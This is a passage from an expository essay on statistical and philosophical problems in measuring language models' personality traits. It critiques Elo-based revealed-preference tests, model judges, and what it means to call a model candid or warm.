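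Vernon favoured a different summary for complicated matching problems, the contingency coefficient:

C = √(χ² / (χ² + *N*)).

*N* is the number of judgements, and χ² measures how far the table departs from one in which the answers don't depend on the texts. For the invented matrix, C is about 0.70, against a maximum of 0.87 for a table of this size. However, C treats consistent mistakes the same as correct answers. If every reader called the patient texts "formal" and the formal texts "patient", and got the rest right, C would reach its maximum while the matching score was 50%. A high C with a mediocre matching score suggests that readers can tell the texts apart but the experimenter's labels for them are wrong.

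### Sensitivity and bias

Some readers call many replies "candid", whether or not they are. If one looks only at the candid replies, these readers seem very good at recognising candour. Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell two things apart (*sensitivity*) from a general tendency to favour one answer (*bias*).

Imagine that readers see one reply at a time and must call it "candid" or "tactful". Half the replies are candid and half are tactful. A *hit* is a candid reply that a reader calls candid, and a *false alarm* is a tactful reply that a reader calls candid. Sensitivity is

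d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. A common measure of bias is

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)],

which is 0 for a reader with no leaning and negative for one who leans towards "candid".

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | d′ | c |
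|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader without a leaning | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Reader who likes "candid" | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 1.64 | −0.82 |

The reader who likes "candid" does better on the candid replies and worse overall, but the two can tell the replies apart about equally well. Somebody who calls everything candid has 100% hits and no sensitivity at all. (The normal curve has no finite position for 0% or 100%, so researchers usually nudge such figures inwards by half a judgement before converting them.)

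An experimenter can instead show two replies together and ask which one is candid. A fondness for the word then makes no difference, because the reader has to use it exactly once. Suppose each reply gives the reader an impression of candour that varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for candid and tactful replies differ by d′. The reader picks the reply that makes the stronger impression. The difference between two such impressions has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the proportion correct corresponds to d′/√2 on the normal curve. Turned round, this gives

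d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct).

A reader with a d′ of 1 will be right 76% of the time when choosing between two replies shown side by side, but at most about 69% of the time when choosing between two words for a single reply. Raw percentages from the two formats are therefore not comparable. Readers may prefer whichever reply comes first, so the experimenter should vary the order.

Neither formula quite fits a test with four adjectives, but one can get a rough answer by taking each word in turn and treating the other three as "not this". For the invented matrix:

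| Adjective | Given to texts meant to show it | Given to the other texts | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| candid | 70% | 15% | 1.56 |
| playful | 85% | 5% | 2.68 |
| patient | 40% | 15% | 0.78 |
| formal | 60% | 13% | 1.36 |

Readers misapplied "candid" and "patient" equally often, at 15%. Reluctance alone to use "patient" would have reduced wrong uses as well as correct ones, so it can't explain the poor result for that word. The patient replies either don't sound patient or also sound like something else.

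### Eight hundred judgements of four texts

If 200 readers each judge the same four replies from one model, the experimenter has 800 judgements but only four texts. Treating the judgements as independent gives the 63.75% score a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which is far too small if she wants to say anything about replies she didn't test.

The calculation above for twenty guessers has the same weakness, because it is valid only if they guess independently. Suppose instead that all twenty sort the texts by the same full set of rules, such as that formal writing has long sentences and playful writing has exclamation marks. They will all produce the same pairing. If the rules are unrelated to how the experimenter assigned the traits, that pairing has a 1 in 24 chance of being entirely correct, so twenty perfect scores would be no better evidence than one.

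Vernon (1936) pointed out in *A note on the standard error in the contingency matching technique* that a matching result has two standard errors, one for variation among judges and one for variation among the sets of material they match. He wanted fairly large numbers of both judges and sets. As a guide, he asked that each number, multiplied by the number of items in a set, come to at least 100. With four texts to a set, that means at least 25 judges and 25 sets. The 200 readers here are plenty by that standard, but a single set of four texts is far too few, and adding readers can't make up for it.

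Herbert Clark's "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy" (1973) made a similar argument about the psychology of language. Researchers would test many people on a small selection of words and then announce a finding about, say, nouns in general. Their statistics treated the people as a sample from a larger population, but treated the words as though no others existed. Such a result may well hold for new people reading the same words, but it might not hold for new words, so Clark argued that researchers should treat the words as a sample too.

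The remedy in use today is a model with *crossed random effects*. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a correct answer = β + *u*(reader) + *w*(text).

β is the overall level of success, *u* accounts for differences in readers' skill, and *w* accounts for differences in how easy the texts are. The effects are "random" because the statistical model treats these readers and texts as draws from larger populations. They are "crossed" because each reader judges several texts and each text has several readers. If every trait uses the same prompts, the statistical model should also include a term for the prompt.

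A simpler calculation, in percentages rather than log-odds, shows why the texts matter so much:

(standard error)² = reader variance / readers + text variance / texts + remaining variance / judgements.

Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between readers and 15 between texts. Both figures are invented.

| Readers | Texts | Judgements | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
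| 200 | 4 | 800 | 7.7 points |
| 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 7.5 points |
| 200 | 100 | 800 | 2.3 points |

Giving each of the original 200 readers four replies from a pool of 100 cuts the standard error by more than two thirds without adding any judgements. Recruiting ten times as many readers instead would barely reduce it. The pool also gives the experimenter 25 replies for each trait.

Treating the texts as fixed is fine if the question is only about those texts, such as whether readers can tell apart the sample replies on OpenAI's website. Most developers want to draw conclusions about the assistant, though, which requires the texts to be a fair sample of what it writes. A claim about language models in general would also need a sample of models.

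Nelson notes that when a single researcher matches all the pets to their owners, the test strictly measures whether she can detect a resemblance. Likewise, if a single model classifies all the replies, the result measures what that model can detect, and 200 runs of it are not equivalent to judgments from 200 different readers.

### Ratings from pairs

A judge can't realistically match 150 texts to 150 adjectives, so tests with long lists of traits present two traits at a time. A list of 150 has 11,175 possible pairs. The trait the judge chooses wins that pair, and the test combines the results into a ranking.

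The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each trait *i* a strength *sᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*sᵢ* − *sⱼ*)).

Two traits of equal strength each win half the time when paired, and a trait whose strength is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the results, so traits that were never paired can still be compared through the opponents they shared. The same formula appears under other names, and Li and colleagues used it in a neural network that ranks questionnaire statements, one of the baselines for their own model.

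Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players, use the same curve on a different scale:

expected score of *i* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rⱼ* − *Rᵢ*)/400)).

A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 0.76. After each contest the ratings change by

new *Rᵢ* = old *Rᵢ* + K × (result − expected score),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. If "candid" and "formal" both start at 1,000 and K is 32, a win for "candid" moves them to 1,016 and 984. Because Elo works through the contests one at a time, the final ratings depend somewhat on their order. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. If the model and the judge don't change during the experiment, the order means nothing, and it is better to fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the results or to average Elo ratings over many shuffled orders.

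Both methods assume that a trait's strength doesn't depend on which trait it is paired with, which is doubtful for adjectives. "Candid" might beat "playful", "playful" beat "patient", and "patient" beat "candid", each by a clear margin, and no set of strengths could reproduce that. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the win rates predicted from the fitted strengths with the observed ones, pair by pair.

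Both kinds of rating are also ipsative, because the formulas use only differences. Compare two imaginary assistants:

| | candid | playful | patient | formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Assistant B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If these numbers were the true strengths of the traits, B would show all four far more strongly than A. But "candid" leads "playful" by 1 in both, so it wins 73% of the time in both, and every other pair also has the same win rate in A as in B. We therefore can't tell A from B using the contest results. Software that fits the model has to set the level by convention, for example by making the strengths average zero. Elo keeps the average constant automatically, because the winner gains as many points as the loser loses.

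A trait's rating can therefore fall even when the trait hasn't changed. If a developer trains an assistant to be more playful and "playful" gains 90 points on this list of four, the other three must lose an average of 30 points each. Somebody who looked only at "candid" might report that the training had made the assistant less candid. The fixed total also distorts correlations. When scores on four traits must add up to the same total and vary equally, the average correlation between them is −1/3 whatever the assistants are like, so the arithmetic alone would tend to make candid assistants look less playful and patient. Okada and colleagues cite such spurious dependencies as one reason not to score forced-choice questionnaires by simple counting.

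### Thurstonian models

Psychologists have a partial way round this. Thurstonian item response models, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, assume that each statement has a hidden appeal to the respondent, and that the respondent favours the statement with the greater appeal. In the version that Okada and colleagues used, the appeal is

μ = *a* × θ.

Here θ is the respondent's level on the trait the statement measures, and *a* is how strongly the statement reflects that trait. *a* is negative for a statement that counts against the trait. The model predicts the choice from the difference between the two appeals and from thresholds specific to that pair. The thresholds can account for a bias towards one of the statements if it affects all respondents equally, much as c accounts for bias in signal detection.

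The trait levels can be recovered largely because some statements count against a trait. Suppose an assistant has a candour of 2 and a patience of 1, and every *a* is 1 or −1. Comparing "candid" with "patient" gives 2 − 1 = 1. An assistant with a candour of 5 and a patience of 4 gives the same result, which is the ipsative problem again. Comparing "evasive" with "patient" gives −2 − 1 = −3 for the first assistant and −5 − 4 = −9 for the second. The first comparison gives the difference between the two levels and the second gives the negative of their sum, so together they determine both levels. Statements that reflect their traits with unequal strength also help, though usually less. These informative pairs are the hardest to match for desirability, because "evasive" is much less flattering than "patient".

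Even then, the recovered level only places a respondent relative to the others in the data. Okada and colleagues had each language model answer as 50 different personas, which provided the variation needed for this comparison. A tester who has only one assistant and no comparison group can't interpret its level this way.

The model also works only if each statement measures one trait and means the same to every respondent. Li and colleagues name two further limitations of such models, which treat traits as having linear effects and items as independent of one another. The items are not independent if the appeal of "candid" depends on the word beside it, so one of the rival models they tested adds a separate term for each block of statements. The effects are not linear for words that describe a moderate amount of something. "Fairly outspoken" fits a moderately outspoken assistant better than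 a timid one or one that never holds back. Unfolding models handle such words by letting the appeal peak where the statement matches the respondent's level of the trait.

These statistical methods were built for respondents who describe themselves. In a matching test, a reader judges text written by the assistant, so the statistical model would need terms for both, and many more judgements to estimate them. A developer who wants to know whether the assistant is candid, not just more candid than playful, would often do better to also have readers rate each reply's candour on an ordinary scale, even though some readers will give high marks to any reply they like.

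## What is measured when a model picks a trait and another model names it?

In the cover-letter test, the experimenter knows which reply she meant to be candid, so she can count the readers' mistakes. She can't do that in a revealed-preference test, because the model picks the trait without naming it. The term comes from economics, but economists can see the purchases from which they infer a shopper's preferences.

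### The procedure

Maiya and colleagues designed the test to measure how training changed their models' characters. In each trial, a program draws two adjectives from a list of 144, which includes everyday words like "warm" and "blunt" and a few obscure ones like "satisficing". The model adopts one of them while it answers a request from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers tell the model in the system prompt that it doesn't need to state or justify its choice, because doing so would confuse the user. GLM 4.5 Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, then names the trait. The named trait wins, and both traits' Elo ratings change accordingly.

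The researchers calculated the ratings from 25,000 replies, or about 350 contests per adjective. They did this before and after training a character into a model, then compared the two sets to see which ratings had changed most.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the changes mostly matched the intended characters. Training on the *flourishing* and *loving* constitutions lowered traits such as "arrogant". The flourishing model moved further towards ethics and away from sycophancy, while the loving one became more contemplative and gentle. Training on a deliberately malevolent character made the model more argumentative and less remorseful. The constitutions describe only the traits the researchers wanted, so the researchers interpreted the drop in opposing traits as a sign that training had changed the character as a whole. Some traits had to drop, because Elo points gained by one trait are lost by another,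 so it is more informative that the opposing traits were the ones that dropped.

Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B leaned towards "methodical" and "formal", Llama towards "colloquial", and Gemma 3 4B towards "excitable" and "anxious". The average correlation between the three small models' trait rankings was 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. After training on the loving constitution, it rose to 0.87. The ratings also spread further apart, which the researchers describe as the assistant becoming more "opinionated".

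The test used three versions of the instruction. The model was told to choose the trait "you would most like to adopt", the trait that "feels most like you", or a trait "randomly". This was meant as a check on stability, and the results are shown in charts of the largest changes, without a figure for how closely the three rankings agree. But the three instructions are for different tasks. The first is about what the model would like to be and the second is about what it is already like, and a model could answer these differently, as a person might.

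The third version is nearly a control. A model that obeyed it perfectly would choose each trait half the time, so a trait that still came out well ahead would owe its lead to something other than preference. If training raised "gentle" as much under "randomly" as under "most like to adopt", it would probably have changed how the replies read, and not only what the model chooses. (The control is imperfect because language models are bad at choosing at random and may fall back on a favourite.)

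### Nine models from nine developers

Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, applied the test to nine models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They kept the 144 adjectives and the judge, and ran 10,256 trials per model. The models' rankings of the adjectives were similar, with a mean correlation of 0.763 across the 36 pairs of models. The lowest correlation was 0.636, between Qwen3 and Trinity, and the highest was 0.906, between Claude and GPT-5.1. Six of the nine models ranked "structured" first, and all nine ranked "foolish" and "sycophantic" in the bottom fifteen.

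The models agreed most about the traits at the top and bottom of the list. The standard deviation of a trait's rank across models was 9.2 places at the top, 15.7 at the bottom and 22.5 in the middle (ranks 51 to 100). "Poetic" varied by 36.8 places and "playful" by 31.1. Krishna and colleagues conclude that developers have converged on a systematic, methodical and analytical assistant, and that any differences in personality between models lie in the middle of the list.

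Ranks exaggerate this pattern. If the ratings followed a normal curve with an assumed standard deviation of 200 points, adjectives would be crowded near the average and sparse at the ends. A 50-point difference between two models would then move a trait about 14 places in the middle of the list, but only about 2 near the top. An average rank near either end also limits how much the models can disagree. If a trait's average rank over nine models is 5, no model can have ranked it lower than 37th. The models may well differ most over "poetic" and "playful", but comparing the ratings themselves would give better evidence of this.

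Krishna and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model whose users complained that its successor was colder. "Poetic" fell from 29th in GPT-4o to 124th in GPT-5.1, "enthusiastic" fell 47 places, and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. This is probably the best evidence that the rankings reflect something real, since users noticed a change without any judge's help. Strikingly, GPT-5.1's ranking correlates less with GPT-4o's (0.831) than with Claude's.

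### A lead without a preference

The rating combines three effects, so a trait can win these contests because the model chooses it more often, because the model is better at showing it than at showing the alternative, or because the judge names it too readily.

Let *p* be how often the model chooses trait A over trait B. Let *a* be how often the judge says A when the model chose A, and *b* how often the judge says A when the model chose B. Then A wins a share of the contests equal to

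*w* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose A is "structured" and B is "poetic", and the model has no preference at all, so *p* is 0.5. The judge says "structured" for 95% of the replies the model meant to be structured and for 30% of those it meant to be poetic. Then

*w* = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.625.

On the Elo scale, winning 62.5% of the time corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.625 / 0.375) ≈ 89 points.

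So "structured" comes out 89 points ahead of "poetic", and somebody reading the chart would say that the model prefers to be structured.

The 30% could arise in more than one way. The model may write poetic replies that the judge misreads, or it may fail to be poetic, as it might when the user wants a spreadsheet formula. If 40% of its poetic attempts come out as ordinary replies, and the judge reasonably calls three quarters of those "structured", the result is also 30%.

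Quite different models can produce the same score:

| The model's real preference | Chooses A | Judge says A when it chose A | Judge says A when it chose B | A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 95% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Mild, for A | 62.5% | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Strong, for B | 25% | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |

In the last row the model chooses B three times out of four and A still wins.

An experimenter who knew *a* and *b* could work backwards to the model's choices:

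*p* = (*w* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To find *a* and *b*, the experimenter would tell the model to be structured in some trials and poetic in others, then have the same judge label those replies. This assumes that the model shows a trait equally well whether it was told to or picked the trait itself. The correction also needs many replies for each pair, and 144 adjectives make 10,296 pairs. Krishna and colleagues had about one trial per pair for each model, so they couldn't have corrected each pair separately even with a perfect estimate of the judge's errors.

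Maiya and colleagues are partly protected because they report changes in ratings. If *a* and *b* stay the same, training can change *w* only by changing the model's choices. But training may well change *a* and *b*. Suppose a model chooses between "gentle" and "blunt" with the same 95% and 30% as above, and after training on the loving constitution it writes so tenderly that the judge calls half of its blunt attempts "gentle". The win rate for "gentle" rises from 62.5% to 72.5% and its lead from 89 to 168 points, although the model still chooses each trait half the time.

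If a model sounds gentle even when it is trying to be blunt, it is still gentle in one sense, and that is enough for a researcher who only wants to know how the model comes across. The ratings can reasonably be read as a measure of which traits the replies seem to show to this judge under this instruction, but calling them a measure of "preference" overstates what they show.

### Noise that looks like character

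When the judge has to guess, every win rate moves towards 50% and every rating towards the average of 1,000. This affects one of Krishna and colleagues' findings. They call some models more "creative" because those models' ratings for traits such as "poetic", "artistic" and "playful" are closer to 1,000. They also find that the same models' ratings cluster more tightly around 1,000 in general (a correlation of 0.87), and interpret this as a more neutral identity.

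But noise would produce the same result. GPT-5.1 had the lowest average rating for creative traits, at 757. A trait with that rating beats an average opponent about 20% of the time. If a second model had exactly the same preferences but wrote half its replies so blandly that the judge could only guess, the trait would win 35% of the time, halfway between 20% and 50%, for a rating of about 890. The second model would look more creative than GPT-5.1 because it is worse at the task. This possibility is worth taking seriously because one of the three developers whose models scored as more creative is Mistral, and the Mistral model tested, Ministral, has only 14 billion parameters.

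Noise could also account for some of the convergence that Maiya and colleagues found, because random error lowers the correlation between two sets of ratings. If half the variation in each model's ratings before training had been noise, a true correlation of 0.87 between models would have appeared as about 0.44. That much noise seems unlikely, because with 350 contests per adjective the sampling error of a rating is around 20 points. Running the test twice on the same model before training would measure the noise directly.

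A judge's consistent biases make models look more alike. The same judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was used for all nine of Krishna and colleagues' models. If it names "structured" too often and "mystical" too rarely, it will shift every model's ranking in the same direction. If this bias varied as much from adjective to adjective as the models' own preferences did, two models with unrelated preferences would show a correlation of 0.5. The real bias may be much smaller, but with only one judge, we can't tell how much of the 0.763 correlation comes from the models' own preferences.

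### Choosing on request

Even a perfect record of the model's choices would only show how it behaves when told to choose. In ordinary use, people rarely ask an assistant to choose between being pedantic and being sarcastic, and it is usually neither. If it picks "pedantic" every time, the test shows that it adopts pedantry more readily than sarcasm, but its replies to ordinary questions might show no pedantry.

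The instruction also encourages the model to exaggerate the trait. A model told to be consistently warm will probably be warmer than it is by default, and the ratings can't show by how much. To learn about default behaviour, an experimenter has to collect replies without a trait instruction and have judges describe them.

Another kind of revealed-preference test avoids some of these difficulties by looking at which actions a model chooses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes one that gives a model 3,000 dilemmas about AI risk, each with a choice of actions. Each choice counts as a win for the values that support the chosen action over those that support the rejected one, and Elo ratings computed from these results rank sixteen values. The model states its choice explicitly, so nobody has to infer it from the prose style. Somebody still has to decide which values each action supports, and mistakes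 there would distort the ranking. The method also suits some traits better than others. A dilemma could test candour by including a drawback to being candid, but it is hard to think of one that would test whether a model is "playful".

### Is GLM 4.5 Air a base model?

Krishna and colleagues describe their judge as a "relatively unbiased, base model". A base model has been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions or behave like an assistant. This matters because a judge with assistant training may have learned the same idea of a "warm" or "structured" reply as the models it judges.

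Krishna and colleagues' use of GLM 4.5 Air as a judge appears to be a mistake. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), describes GLM-4.5-Base as a separate model with no training on instruction data. GLM 4.5 Air, without "Base" in its name, is an assistant. Maiya and colleagues used it as one, giving it a constitution in a system prompt, having it play the character, and supplying the opening words of the reasoning it writes before it answers. Unless Krishna and colleagues used a base version without naming it, their judge had the kind of training they wanted to avoid.

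Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that true base models are hard to find, and suggest that future work use Trinity-Large-TrueBase, which came out shortly after their experiment. That would remove the assistant training, but a model that has never learned to follow instructions may be a poor judge. Their decision to leave GLM 5 and its relatives out of the test was a sounder precaution. They didn't want GLM judging GLM, because Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) had reported in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that model judges can favour their own output.

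### Can models recognise a character?

The most severe test of model judges, *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has them identify who is speaking, a simpler task than naming the trait a reply shows. A model reads a line from a known character and the response from an unknown one, then divides its confidence among four candidates, each with a written profile. Most of the 28,565 items come from English novels and some from Chinese screenplays. A third set, with five candidates, comes from videos in which an expert explains a subject to five people, from a child to a fellow expert.

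The test uses difficult wrong answers. For the novels and screenplays, three programs that measure similarity of meaning compared the character profiles, and each supplied the character closest to the right answer as a wrong option. Zhou and colleagues also removed very short responses and every item for which the model Qwen-max gave the right speaker more than 50% confidence, which left about a quarter of the original pool.

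The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 68.8% right. GPT-4o got 40.9%, and GLM-4.5, a larger model from the same family as the judge in the two trait studies, got 59.1%. Twenty volunteers, all undergraduates or doctoral students, averaged 90.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models aren't yet fit to judge role-play, since a judge that can't tell who is speaking is unlikely to be able to assess how well the part was played.

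The humans and the models answered different questions, so the gap between 68.8% and 90.8% isn't a fair measure. Zhou and colleagues showed the volunteers only fifty items, drawn from those that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had answered wrongly with high confidence. DeepSeek-R1 would have scored zero on these items, though it got 64.8% on the whole set. They argue that the choice was conservative, because people would do even better on easier material. But an item that is hard for DeepSeek-R1 may be easy for a person. In one published example, the unknown speaker refers to "Mr. Weasley", which rules out Ron, who would have said "Dad". Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose Ron with 85% confidence. Selecting a model's confident mistakes will tend to collect items like this one, so the volunteers' score doesn't tell us how people would do on the rest.

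The filter also affects the models' scores. Zhou and colleagues accept that it may make the set especially hard for Qwen models and similar ones, and they recommend using several models to choose items in future. Some items are also flawed. One lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates, and a model split its answer evenly between them without losing confidence in either. The right answer was Tom Sawyer.

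Still, *PersonaEval* gives good reason not to assume that a model can recognise a character just because it writes fluently about one. Two of its smaller results are useful for trait tests. Asking the same model three or five times and taking the majority answer made almost no difference, so its mistakes were mostly not random. Models built to reason at length did better than others, which suggests newer judges would score higher than these models from 2025.

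Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, compared three model judges' ratings of role-play quality with people's. Five people compared the two conversations in each of 200 pairs, and the majority answer counted as correct. Where all five agreed, the best judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave the same answer 73.9% of the time. All three judges did worse as the people agreed less.

The decline is only weak evidence against the models, since a sixth person would show it too. If the five people are a sample from a larger group, and any split of opinion in that group was equally likely before they answered, the chance that the next person sides with the majority is 4/7 (57%) after a 3–2 vote and 6/7 (86%) after a 5–0 vote. The 73.9% is more worrying because it is below the 86% one might expect from another person on the clearest cases. Ye and colleagues are more positive and call the model judgements generally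 consistent with human ones.

They also found that judges came closer to human scores when they scored several replies together rather than one at a time. Correlation improved by 15% to 25%, depending on the judge. In the trait studies, GLM 4.5 Air receives one reply at a time, so it can't compare replies.

### Checks on easy cases

Researchers who use a model as a judge often report that people agree with it. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, includes an influential check of this kind. They found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, used GPT-4.1-mini to score how strongly replies showed each trait, and validated those scores against human ratings.

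*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows the same approach, and its design shows the weakness. Two people looked at pairs of replies in which the judge had scored one below 20 out of 100 and the other above 70. Agreement on such pairs is evidence only against gross errors. If the judge's scoring errors had a standard deviation of 15 points, it would order two replies correctly 99% of the time when they differed by 50 points, but only 68% of the time when they differed by 10. In a revealed-preference test, a model that is being "reflective" rather than "contemplative" will produce differences closer to the 10-point case.

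Such checks can also be very small. *Steering at the Source* (2026) had three people, none of them native English speakers, assess ten pairs per persona. A judge that agreed with people on only 75% of pairs would still agree with them on all ten about 6% of the time.

Confidence in one judge model tends to carry over to its replacement. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) replaced GPT-4.1-mini with gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers could run themselves. The two judges produced similar curves on three traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy), and the researchers then used gpt-oss-20b for 53 traits. They call the work exploratory, and they sensibly compared the judges on a third model's text so that neither was grading its own. But gpt-oss-20b was also one of the two models under study. For fifty of the traits, the human ratings cover other traits and support gpt-oss-20b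 only indirectly, through its agreement with GPT-4.1-mini.

*PERSONA* (2026) reports better results. GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated at 0.91 with those of three human experts, who used the same five-point scale and didn't know how strongly the researchers had pushed the model towards each trait. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a different company, did about as well. This is the most direct answer to the objection that the method is circular, though a high correlation is easier to get when some texts show a trait very strongly and others hardly show it.

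Model judges do best when the trait is obvious. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to prefer owls and used a keyword search to find replies that mentioned them. A human annotator agreed with the search on all 340 replies they checked, and the majority of a panel of seven models agreed on 339. Evil is harder to judge. In *Tracing Persona Vectors*, GPT-4.1 agreed perfectly with people about sadism but missed more cases of idealism, meaning evil done for a supposedly good cause. A trait like "playful" is presumably easier to spot than one like "wise", and a single figure for a judge's accuracy doesn't show this difference.

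*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) contains the check most relevant to the revealed-preference test. Four annotators, who knew neither the intended trait nor the model judge's score, read 100 replies that a model had written while playing a character with that trait. They clearly saw one end of the trait scale in 79% of the replies, so about a fifth contained little for any judge to find. The model judge kept 82% of the replies in which the annotators had seen the intended trait. A reply can evidently fail either because it doesn't show the trait clearly or because the judge rejects it even though it does, and the researchers measured these failures separately. But the annotators were the researchers' colleagues and acquaintances, and there were only about ten replies for each of the ten trait scales.

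### When the judges agree with one another

Using several model judges improves on using one only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they all make mistakes on the same texts, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) gives some reason to worry. When model judges compared replies to personalised prompts, two models agreed 68.6% of the time on average (Cohen's kappa 0.51), while a model and a human agreed only 35.3% of the time (kappa 0.01), so the models had a good deal in common that the humans didn't share. The gap was much smaller for persona consistency, the quality closest to our subject. Models agreed with each other 46.7% of the time and with humans 38.9%, and both kappas were low.

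Poor agreement between models and humans means less if the humans also disagree with one another. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) reports both kinds of agreement, though for traits of users rather than of models. The human evaluators agreed moderately with each other and less with the models. Models and people agreed more on how users ranked on a trait than on their exact scores. The sample was small, and models could score only some of the traits reliably.

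Maiya and colleagues' experiment has a more specific circularity. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the in-character replies that the small models learned to imitate, and then named the traits in the small models' replies. If GLM has its own way of sounding loving, the models learned it, and GLM would recognise it more easily than a human reader might. This could raise the ratings of the intended traits. It could also make the three models' results more alike, and so contribute to the rise from 0.44 to 0.87.

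Self-preference in the usual sense, where a judge gives higher marks to text like its own, is a greater danger when the judge must say which reply is better. Maiya and colleagues also asked GLM 4.5 Air which of two replies was more coherent while staying in character. It chose their trained Llama model over the same model with only a system prompt 89.2% of the time. They kept only verdicts that stayed the same when the replies were swapped, which removes any preference for the first position but not a preference for replies that resemble the judge's own.

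They acknowledge this, warning that model-based judgements may introduce "bias and circularity" and that using human raters and repeating the test with other judges would strengthen the findings. Krishna and colleagues also accept that the judge may have influenced their conclusions, and add that they tested only single replies, while a model's personality can shift during a conversation. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more modest claim. Its scores are meant to estimate the personality that people would perceive in a model's dialogue, not its "true" personality, and it compares two judges. On that reading, human perception is the right standard for the judge, and a revealed-preference test with human readers would be a reasonable way to apply it.

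Krishna and colleagues have published all their replies, so anyone can have people or other models name the traits again. But the model was told not to reveal which trait it picked, so the replies don't record its choice, and human readers wouldn't recover it either. A future experiment could have the model write its choice on a separate line before it answers, and delete that line before the judge sees the reply. The experimenter could then count the choices directly and use the judge only to find out how well each trait came across.

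## What is claimed when a model is said to have a stated trait?

An experimenter who could count a model's choices directly would still have to decide what "the model is candid" means. People use the sentence to make three different claims:

- **Reading claim:** the model's text reads as candid.
- **Tendency claim:** the model tends to act candidly across the situations that call for candour.
- **Motive claim:** the model acts candidly because of something like a value or motive, such as a concern that the user should know the truth.

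The assistant in the cover-letter test could satisfy only the reading claim if it opened with a confident "Not ready" but missed the worst fault in the letter. It could also satisfy the tendency claim without having the motive. If training had simply rewarded it for criticising drafts, it would name the faults in a bad letter as a candid adviser would, but not out of concern for the user.

The reading claim is true if suitable readers would find the text candid, and a matching test checks this fairly directly. The tendency claim is true if the assistant usually says unwelcome things when there are any to say, including in conversations that haven't happened yet. A matching test provides little evidence for the tendency claim unless the replies come from many ordinary requests that don't instruct the assistant to show the trait. Even then, somebody has to know what was wrong with each letter,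 because a reply that leaves out a fault can still seem candid.

The motive claim is true if something in the model that functions as a value causes the candid replies. A matching test adds almost no evidence for this claim, because two assistants with different motives could write identical replies, and readers would have no grounds for giving them different adjectives.

### Where agreement is part of the fact

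Philosophers call a property *response-dependent* if having it consists at least partly in how suitable observers respond. Colour is the usual example. Cheng's *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* lists value and goodness among the other things that philosophers have tried to explain through dispositions. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* describes a hypothetical disc that would give Lewis a sensation of yellow if he and the disc came together. We could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or both.

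How a text reads depends on both the text and its readers. If nearly all competent readers find a reply candid, no further fact about how it reads could show that they are all mistaken, because their agreement is part of what makes it true that the reply reads as candid.

This is only part of the claim, because the readers must also be suitable and the conditions fair. A panel unused to British understatement might agree that a reply is "evasive" when most of its intended readers would find it blunt. Lewis also notes that bringing the viewer and the disc together might change either of them, and a list of adjectives can likewise change the people who read it.

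Agreement doesn't have this role in the tendency claim. Salt would dissolve in water even if everyone agreed that it wouldn't, and an assistant that invents references still invents them if its readers think it is honest. Readers do have authority over what the trait word means. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, argues that having an attitude consists mainly of acting in patterns that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of it. If this is also true of traits, ordinary readers can correct an experimenter who counts insults as candour. But the assistant's behaviour determines whether it fits the pattern, and its reasons for that behaviour determine whether it has the motive.

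### Warm, honest and patient

The three claims differ in importance from one adjective to another.

| | Reading claim | Tendency claim | Motive claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm | The tone seems friendly | It responds to a user's distress even when the request is for a spreadsheet formula | Something like concern for the user produces the friendliness |
| honest | The reply seems sincere | It avoids misleading people and admits its mistakes | It gives weight to the truth, even when a falsehood would please |
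| patient | The reply seems unhurried | It explains something a fifth time without becoming curt | Something like care that the user understands keeps it going |

For "warm", the reading claim may cover most of what a user wants. People who complained that GPT-4o's successor was colder were mostly describing how its replies read, and it's unlikely that they were all wrong about that. The motive still matters to someone who relies on the assistant for companionship and believes that it cares.

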